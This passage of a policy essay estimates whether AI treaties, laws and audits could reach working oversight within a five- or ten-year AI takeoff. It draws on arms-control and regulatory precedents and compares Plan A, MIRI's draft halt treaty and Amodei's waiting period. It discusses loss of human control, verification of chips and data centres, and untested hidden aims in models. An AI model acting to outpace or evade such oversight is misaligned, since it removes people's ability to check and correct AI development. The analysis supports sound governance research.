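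Guest also thought there was about a 70% chance that countries would be mostly following the agreement within six months of signing it, but had not checked how long verification usually takes to set up. Of the seven international agreements in the table with working oversight, only the test ban had it within six months, and it relied on detectors the powers already owned. Chemical weapons inspectors started work more than four years after their treaty was signed. Governments might well obey an AI agreement before any inspectors arrived, but until then their rivals would have to trust that they were doing so.

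### Why finished treaties give the wrong average

All five of Guest's averages leave out talks that never produced an agreement. Suppose governments start ten sets of talks. Six finish, after four years on average, and the other four are still open after twenty years. Counting each open negotiation as twenty years raises the average from four years to (6 × 4 + 4 × 20)/10 = 10.4 years, which is a minimum because the open talks haven't ended.

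Statisticians can include a negotiation still open after twenty years by recording its length as "at least twenty years", but they need a list of the open and failed talks. Guest looked for data on what share of proposed agreements are ever made and found none.

Trade talks show the same problem. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* reports that 88 regional trade agreements took 28 months on average. That average excludes the Doha Round of global trade talks, which had then been running for ten years with no end in sight. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) found a median of about 645 days, or 21 months, for trade deals since 1990. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took nearly fourteen years. These figures also measure the time from the start of talks to signature, so they exclude talks that collapsed.

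The table has thirteen international measures on nuclear technology, ozone and weapons. Seven reached working oversight, after about ten years on average if the Non-Proliferation Treaty's oversight is dated from its first inspections. Only four of the thirteen had it within ten years of the alarm. Six never got it, partly because the landmine and cluster munitions treaties were never meant to have inspectorates.

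### Fewer verified agreements since the 1990s

Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, by their strongest form of oversight. Agreements in the top category let an independent body check compliance. Those in the next category have governments report on themselves, and those in the third only let members raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

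Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think verification requires rivals to trust each other somewhat, to have a lot to lose from undetected cheating, and to have no other way to detect it. In their view, these conditions all held from the late Cold War until hopes for good relations with Russia collapsed.

The counts give a small bilateral deal the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they only roughly measure how much inspection took place. Inspections also continued to spread in the 2000s under older agreements. In 2004, for example, the IAEA gained wider access in most of the European Union under a protocol from the 1990s. A decade with no new verified agreements could mean that governments tried and failed, as they did with biological weapons in 2001, or that they hardly tried.

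### Five explanations and too few cases

Five explanations for speed come up repeatedly: few deciders, an existing institution, a crisis, industry support and ease of checking. If each is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, but only fourteen measures in the table have reached working oversight. Several explanations also tend to apply to the same case. American accounting reform had a scandal, a single legislature, an experienced profession and books that auditors could already read, so we can't tell from it which of these made it fast.

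The cases are also hand-picked, mostly because they are famous or concern AI, and some influenced each other. Better relations between Washington and Moscow in 1963, for instance, helped both the test ban and nuclear safeguards. Several alarm dates could reasonably be a few years earlier or later. One clear counterexample is enough to show that a factor isn't always necessary or isn't always sufficient, but cases like these can't show how many years a factor saves.

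### Few deciders

Most of the fast measures in the table needed the consent of only one government or one industry. Global trade talks also slowed as membership grew. According to VoxEU, the 1947 round took eight months with 19 members, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months with 125. But the 1960 round took only ten months with 40 members, and the later rounds also covered more subjects, so membership may not explain all of the slowdown.

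Lechner and Wüthrich controlled for many such differences and still found that talks lasted about 2% longer for each extra member. At that rate, twenty extra members would make talks about 55% longer.

Having few deciders doesn't guarantee a fast response, though. The missile treaty had only two parties and took more than eight years, and one government's opposition was enough to stop the Baruch Plan. Large groups can also reach a signature quickly, as when 94 countries signed the cluster munitions treaty less than two years after talks began. Those talks allowed voting, so the number of governments that can block a text probably matters more than the number deciding on it.

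The talks on autonomous weapons support this, since they take place under the same consensus rules that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had escaped. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, opponents including the United States and Russia stopped the convention's 128 members from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, a group of experts has two years to draft a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. By one campaign group's count, 98 countries supported a binding text or were open to one.

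*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements and describes a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls. Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to the lists of controlled goods, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. Agreements between two countries avoid this gridlock, but they can collapse when relations worsen, as New START's inspections did.

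### Existing institutions

The Additional Protocol was the quickest of the international agreements to reach working oversight, and the accounting board could start inspecting early because it borrowed existing standards. Wilkinson and colleagues add that after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, the IAEA gave governments a place to negotiate safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked. Preparation can also speed up agreement. The United States had drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons years before other governments were ready for them, which made the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty quicker to agree in 2016.

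The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a counterexample, because it moved quickly even though it was a new organisation. Power companies founded it after the Three Mile Island accident, and it was evaluating plants the next year. It did have existing expertise, since many of its staff came from the navy's reactor programme.

An existing institution can also slow a response down. Negotiations over how to share the work with Euratom delayed IAEA inspections in Western Europe for years. The convention hosting the autonomous weapons talks has staff, meetings and decades of experience, but it decides by consensus. In Simonelli's data, when an international organisation made the first proposal, security talks took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. This doesn't prove that the organisations caused the delay, since governments may leave the hardest security problems to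 them.

An institution therefore seems to help most when it already has the powers, staff or methods a new task needs. If one of its members can veto the task, starting elsewhere may be faster.

### Crises

Wilkinson and colleagues examined this explanation by comparing responses to three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all major economies at about the same time. Governments turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

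In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no international body had authority over the problem. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet it produced few lasting international arrangements. Governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

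Wilkinson and colleagues draw four conditions for success from these cases: the crisis harms all the major powers alike, capable institutions already exist, experts agree on the cause, and someone has the authority to act quickly. The financial crisis met all four. But with only one such success, nobody can tell whether all four are needed or whether two would be enough.

Crises had mixed effects in the older cases too. The WorldCom fraud prompted the US Senate to pass a strict accounting bill in under three weeks, but the bill was already written. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that poison gas had been used in the Iran–Iraq war, but countries didn't sign the chemical weapons treaty until nearly nine years later. The American chip controls and the biological weapons treaty came without any comparable shock.

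Urgency can also fade before the work is done. O'Brien and Gowan (2012), in *What Makes International Agreements Work*, attribute the rapid decisions of the G20, a forum of large economies, during the financial crisis to its small membership. Its members cooperated less once they stopped feeling that they shared an emergency. A crisis therefore seems able to get a prepared measure adopted within weeks, but it is less reliable for work that takes years, such as building an inspectorate.

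### Industry support

Support from American chemical companies helped the ozone treaty, and INPO could not have existed without the power companies. But Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley despite heavy lobbying by accountants, and the US government has repeatedly tightened chip controls against Nvidia's wishes. A government acting under its own laws can therefore move quickly without the industry's consent.

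Industry support also results partly from expected regulation. American CFC makers backed a treaty partly to avoid facing restrictions alone, so counting their support as an independent cause would credit them with some of the effect of government pressure.

Companies can also speed up a measure by making it weaker. Six of them signed the White House accord, which contains no sanctions, about two months after the break-ins that prompted it. Companies have often failed to keep such promises. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García et al., 2026) cites an assessment of companies' voluntary AI commitments to the White House that found average compliance of 53%. Many companies also supported postponing the EU's high-risk rules, and the postponement took only eight months to become law.

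### Ease of checking

Ease of checking seems to affect when oversight starts much more than when governments sign. The biological weapons treaty covers perhaps the hardest weapons to verify, but governments agreed on it quickly by leaving verification out. The test ban and the missile treaty had rules that were easy to check, so oversight began within months of signing, but both took years to negotiate.

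Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, mainly because the Soviet biological programme went undetected for so long under a treaty without inspections. Their comparison covers whether agreements work but doesn't measure how long they take. Even inspectors with strong powers miss things. An opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed.

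Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no significant link, across the same 128 agreements, between the number of verification mechanisms and the share of signatories that failed to ratify. If anything, the share was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification. They suspect that domestic politics better explains failures to ratify, and give the example of the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. But they base this on individual cases and earlier research, since their own data can't test it.

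The database contains only completed agreements, so it can't show how often a demand for inspections ended talks. The biological inspection protocol was never signed, and disagreement over on-site visits delayed the test ban for years. O'Brien and Gowan warn that insisting on strong enforcement can leave governments with a shallow agreement or none.

Governments may be able to make strict terms easier to accept by limiting how long they last. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found in a random sample that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date and other short-term agreements. Part of this gap may exist because governments choose short terms for easier subjects. An end date also requires governments to agree again later, and the United States and Russia had not begun talks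 on a successor when New START expired.

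## Which actions fit into five or ten years

A measure is in time if someone independent can check compliance, and act on what they find, before the takeoff's outcome is settled. As a sum, the condition is:

time to the alarm + time to agree + time to working oversight ≤ length of the takeoff − final stretch

The five or ten years are counted from the start of the takeoff. The final stretch is the period at the end when oversight comes too late to matter, for instance because AI is doing nearly all the research and would finish it before an agency's board could meet to discuss a breach. Nobody knows how long this period would last. The examples below assume one year.

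### Adding up the years

If leaders take a year to become alarmed, the United States and China take four more to agree on a treaty, and checks begin six months later, the whole process takes 5.5 years. That would be a year and a half too long for a five-year takeoff, which leaves four usable years, but would fit within a ten-year takeoff, which leaves nine, with three and a half years to spare.

The four years and the six months come from Oliver Guest's 2023 estimate. His six months referred to compliance, and inspectors would probably take longer to arrive. The table repeats the sum with that estimate and with times from earlier cases.

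| Measure and precedent | Alarm to agreement (years) | Agreement to oversight (years) | Total, with a year before the alarm | Five-year takeoff (limit 4) | Ten-year takeoff (limit 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits using existing standards (US accounting firms) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | Fits | Fits |
| Export rule (US chip controls) | 1.6 | 0 | 2.6 | Fits | Fits |
| Audits needing a new standard (US internal controls) | 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | Just misses | Fits |
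| Law on AI models (EU rules for general-purpose models) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 | Misses | Fits |
| Treaty with quick checks (Guest's estimate) | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Misses | Fits |
| Treaty whose inspectorate starts from nothing (chemical weapons) | 4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | Misses | Just misses |
| Treaty that waits for new chips | 4 | 6–8 | 11–13 | Misses | Misses |
| Treaty without inspections (cluster munitions) | 2.3 | Never | None | Misses | Misses |

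A treaty without inspections could still have some effect. At the pace of the cluster munitions ban, governments would sign it 3.3 years into the takeoff and it would come into force after five years. In a ten-year takeoff, that would leave five years for it to change how companies and armies behave, but rivals would have to trust each other to comply.

The results depend on how long the final stretch lasts. If it lasts three years, a five-year takeoff leaves only two usable years, and even the audits and the export rule come too late unless the alarm comes early. A ten-year takeoff would leave seven, still enough for the EU's law and Guest's treaty.

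Guest's four years is also only a central estimate, with a 90% range of two to eight. The two governments would have to agree within two and a half years of the alarm in a five-year takeoff, or seven and a half in a ten-year one. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which matches Guest's three numbers, the chances of agreeing that quickly are about 13% and 93%. Those figures assume that the talks eventually succeed, which Guest gave only about a 40% chance. Including that chance lowers them to roughly 5% and 37%. So even in a ten-year takeoff, the talks are more likely to fail than to succeed too late.

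### Starting before the alarm

The sums above add the steps one after another, but governments can do some of the work at the same time. If they began hiring and training inspectors when the alarm was raised, the 4.4 years from the chemical weapons case would overlap with the four years of talks. Inspectors would then start work after 5.4 years instead of 9.4, if enough countries had ratified by then.

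Faster talks alone would then save no time. If a ready-made draft cut the talks from four years to one, setting up the inspectorate would still take 4.4 years and the total would stay at 5.4 years. Governments would also have to start setting up the inspectorate early. If they did three years of that work before the alarm, inspectors could begin 2.4 years after it, which fits into a five-year takeoff.

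New chips need the longest head start. If companies begin designing them when the alarm is raised, the chips will be widespread seven to nine years into the takeoff, barely in time for a ten-year takeoff. For the chips to be ready within four years, companies would have to begin work two to four years before the takeoff starts. If the takeoff began in 2026, it is already too late for that, and a verified treaty in a five-year takeoff would have to rely on inspectors and devices added to existing data centres.

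Some of the money spent on early work would be wasted if no agreement followed, but the sums are small beside what companies spend on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

### Why calendar years mislead

Research speeds up during a takeoff, so a year near the end contains much more progress than a year near the beginning. Suppose research speed doubles every two years for ten years. If the first two years produce one unit of progress, the following two-year periods produce two, four, eight and sixteen, for a total of 31. After *t* years the total is 2^(*t*/2) − 1. It reaches 15.5, half of the final total, after about 8.1 years.

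| Years into the takeoff | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all progress so far | 3% | 10% | 23% | 48% | 70% | 100% |

An inspectorate that opens after five and a half years has missed only 18% of the takeoff's progress, although more than half of the time has passed. But progress is faster after that, and the inspectorate has to keep up with it. Changing the limits in the ozone treaty takes about fourteen months from proposal to effect. If members of an AI treaty with the same procedure proposed a change at the start of year nine, a quarter of the takeoff's total progress would happen before the new limit applied.

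Delays also matter more as the takeoff proceeds. An agency that spends the second year of this takeoff arguing over procedure misses about 2% of the progress, while one that spends the ninth year that way misses 21%. The steady doubling is only an illustration, and a chip shortage could slow the growth. But if research accelerates at all, how quickly an agency can change its rules matters more towards the end than when it opened.

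### Three plans with their own dates

Most proposals for governing a takeoff give no dates. Three recent ones include enough detail to compare with these sums.

| Plan | Who has to agree | When | What it would delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) | The United States and China, then others | 2029 | Superintelligence, from 2030 to 2040 |
| Staged halt (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, November 2025) | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | No date | Superintelligence, possibly for decades |
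| Waiting period (Dario Amodei, November 2026) | The US Congress | No date | Each new model's use in AI research, by 60 to 90 days at first |

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario, starting from the present, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes it as a recommendation. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, wants development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

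Under the deal described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could inspect. Companies would still train models there, but only up to a limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it, under safeguards, to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

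The scenario leaves only a year between the deal and the date when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Four years of talks on a full treaty, starting in 2029, would end too late, in 2033, so the plan starts with a stopgap and builds a proper system afterwards. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supportive post, calls the stopgap crude and rushed. The stopgap has to slow research almost at once to allow time to build the rest.

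The plan therefore depends heavily on preparation. Alexander writes that the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to prepare. That is much less than the six to eight years estimated for redesigned chips, mainly because Plan A would start by adding equipment to existing data centres. Some of the methods this equipment needs don't exist yet, so even two years may be optimistic. Engineers would have to begin serious work by 2027 or 2028 to have it working in 2029, before the president in the scenario has made the decision. The AI Futures Project accepts that slower development would make the plan riskier and more expensive, but would still go ahead with it.

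The AI Futures Project ends its plan in 2040 because it thinks a much longer delay would also be dangerous. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The START treaties lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, based on the 2026 count of 20.2 million advanced chips. The group calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But training keeps requiring less computing power, so dangerous work would eventually fit on equipment that nobody could track.

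One objection is that governments won't do this. Kokotajlo concedes on Lawfare's podcast that the scenario assumes the American government follows the group's advice. He and his colleagues put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%. He thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he defends the plan because he considers every alternative he knows of worse.

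Another objection is that chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown. If the deal failed, Kokotajlo expects that a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Under the plan, both sides would then destroy the data centres built since the deal. To make this credible, the scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. Even so, both countries would have to give up their most valuable computers during a crisis, when they would want them most.

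Critics also object to the plan's requirement that companies publish how they train their models, which is meant to let outsiders spot unsafe work. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this could spread a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would not stop it. Kokotajlo replied that forbidding researchers to share ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to a stricter version if governments wanted one. Another commenter would rather restrict the supply of chips than algorithms, and thought that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

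By late July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order and thought the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests starting with domestic regulation. Historically, national laws have produced working oversight in a fraction of the time that treaties needed, which supports this order.

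### A halt in six stages

Four researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would require chips nobody can check to be switched off. They want a halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement and could amend it by consensus, without waiting for every member to ratify.

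An appendix describes one hypothetical route to the agreement. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. In the second stage they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. None of the stages has a calendar date. The incident channel that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but their governments have not agreed to the chip declarations or the warnings about training runs.

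The draft sets deadlines for registering chips once it is in force. The deadlines closely match the time each size of cluster would need to complete a forbidden run.

| Cluster size, in H100 chips or the equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

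A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish such a run in under three hours, before anyone had registered it. Under the draft, governments would therefore start monitoring every site with more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect. If they do, oversight of most of the world's AI chips could begin within days. That may be optimistic, since most countries missed the deadline for their chemical weapons declarations. But large data centres are relatively easy to find, because they use so much power and their suppliers keep sales records.

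The draft's most controversial part is a ban on some AI research, which it includes because algorithms would otherwise keep improving. If they became three times more efficient each year, then after three years a job that needs 16 chips today would need less than one, and governments would have to monitor individual computers. The ban would also be hard to enforce. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and embedded auditors, and accepts that a few researchers using ordinary hardware might escape notice.

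Another weakness is that inspectors can demand entry to a suspected secret site only if the council agrees by consensus. As founding members, the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters majority. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data the inspectorate collects and letting them run their own intelligence operations.

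A halt of decades would probably be harder to sustain than one of ten years, for the reasons Plan A gives for choosing 2040. The draft acknowledges that the agreement may not last as long as its aims require. But it argues that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and that leaders can end a long halt early but may be unable to extend one planned for five years. It also argues against waiting to pause until later, because once an AI can do most AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to control how companies run their finished models. A late halt would need more intrusive inspections and leave less time to set them up.

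### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology's benefits are large. He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader power to pace development.

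Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could later extend the wait substantially, according to a passage Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Of the three plans, this one could take effect soonest, because one legislature can adopt it without China's consent. Congress, for example, passed its accounting reform within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. But the plan would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers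 keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

Adding four months to a five-year takeoff raises the limit in the first table from four years to about 4.3, which is just enough time for audits that need a new standard. A treaty that takes 5.5 years would still come more than a year too late.

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. Häggström, who wants the company to stop altogether, assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control. On that assumption, six 14-day waits would delay the loss of control by 84 days, even if nothing useful happened during them. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take every delay it can, whatever its competitors do.

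Amodei has said the wait may grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't judge from that count how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a few weeks can be useful to a company with a backlog.

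Others have proposed stricter versions. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model. Staff could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor could use the fingerprint to confirm that the company later deployed the same version it had tested. The post also cites the AI Futures Project's idea of allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. That should slow research more than a 60-day wait, because the permitted models would be further behind the newest ones.

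Another question is who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposal partly meets this objection by giving the decision to a government agency. But Congress would have to create the agency's powers, and in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

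### Was a 40% chance of enough time realistic?

In 2023 Yadav estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how long the takeoff lasts, when leaders become alarmed and how quickly they then act. Events since 2023 have changed the outlook for all three.

The alarm has probably come earlier than many people expected in 2023. More than a hundred leaders raised AI at the UN in September 2026, and twenty governments signed an appeal for an institution to oversee it. If that counts as the alarm and the takeoff began at about the same time, the year before the alarm in the first table no longer applies. A treaty on Guest's timetable would then have working oversight after 4.5 years, in early 2031. That is half a year too late for a five-year takeoff, because the final stretch would begin in autumn 2030. Neither the United States nor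 China signed the appeal, so the timetable for a treaty between them may not have started.

Forecasts of the takeoff have become shorter, which leaves less time for an agreement. On the figures above, an agreement has a 13% chance of being reached in time in a five-year takeoff and a 93% chance in a ten-year one, before allowing for talks that fail. If those were the only two possible lengths, the ten-year takeoff would need a probability of about one in three for the average chance to reach 40%. Tom Davidson's 2023 report gave only a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than ten years, and the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are much shorter, unless someone deliberately slows development.

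Governments have moved faster on some types of measure than on others. The EU, California and the US Commerce Department have all put binding rules on AI companies into effect since 2023, while no AI treaty with inspections has reached the drafting stage. Forty per cent therefore looks too high for a verified treaty between the United States and China, and too low for domestic oversight of AI companies.

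### Capacity first or rules first

Since preparation saves so much time, governments could concentrate on it and leave detailed rules until later. An approach called Radical Optionality favours building governments' capacity early, so that they can still choose between actions when the danger is clearer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft lists many suitable steps, including tracking where AI chips are, paying for trials of verification equipment, training evaluators and giving officials regular access to information from AI companies. Nearly all of these steps would be useful whether governments later chose a treaty, a licensing law or no new rules at all.

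The case for delaying rules is that early ones are often wrong. The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties, and its training-compute threshold soon became outdated. A bad rule can also be hard to remove once companies have adapted to it. Trained evaluators, by contrast, can work on whatever turns out to matter.

But an organization that has capacity without legal powers can't stop anyone. Despite its expertise, METR could examine Anthropic only by invitation. A government that waits for clearer evidence may also need a new law at the point in the takeoff when a year's delay would do the most harm.

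Capacity also carries a political risk, because a system that records where every chip is and what AI researchers are working on could help an authoritarian government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges this in its draft but argues that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That is a reason to accept the risk only if courts or other countries can limit how officials use the records.

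Whether to legislate now or wait seems to depend on what people already know how to check. Auditors can already check a company's procedures, so there is little to gain from delaying a law that requires companies to allow this. Nobody has a reliable test for a model's hidden aims, so a detailed rule about them would probably be wrong. In such cases, a legislature could create the legal powers now and let an agency set the numbers, as the EU did when it let the Commission change its threshold. Kokotajlo suggests one such rule, which would require companies to spend, say, 80% of their computing power on serving customers and no more than 20% on research. An agency could change those percentages much faster than a legislature could write a new law.

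### Could AI speed up governance?

AI that speeds up research might also speed up government. In Plan A, voters and politicians come to rely on AI forecasters with good track records, which make convincing predictions about what each policy would do. Alexander presents this as the reason an otherwise slow political system could cope with the 2030s.

In the first table, Guest's treaty takes 4.5 years from the alarm to working oversight. A five-year takeoff with the alarm after one year leaves three years, so AI would have to cut the time by a third. It could plausibly draft and translate texts, compare thousands of proposed amendments, write inspection manuals and search a company's logs for undeclared work. The chemical weapons preparatory commission spent years on tasks like these.

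Other delays have little to do with the amount of work. The chemical weapons talks were held up until the Soviet Union accepted inspections, and the treaty took effect only 180 days after the 65th ratification. Faster drafting would not have shortened either delay. Kokotajlo expects a similar limit on social change, because people will still think at their usual speed even if their AI assistants think a hundred times faster. He expects the pace of change to fall somewhere between those two speeds.

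Governments would also have to trust the advice. The most capable AI models would come from the companies that governments were trying to regulate, and a Chinese minister would have good reason to doubt an American model's assessment of an American proposal. Matching assessments from two rivals' own models would be more persuasive, although models trained in similar ways could share the same mistakes.

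Companies will have the same tools, so if AI makes both a regulator and an AI laboratory twice as fast, the regulator is no better off. The laboratory will probably get the best models first, since it can use them internally before giving anyone else access. In Plan A, the AI advisers become influential in the 2030s, after the deal has slowed research, so they would come too late to help negotiate the deal.
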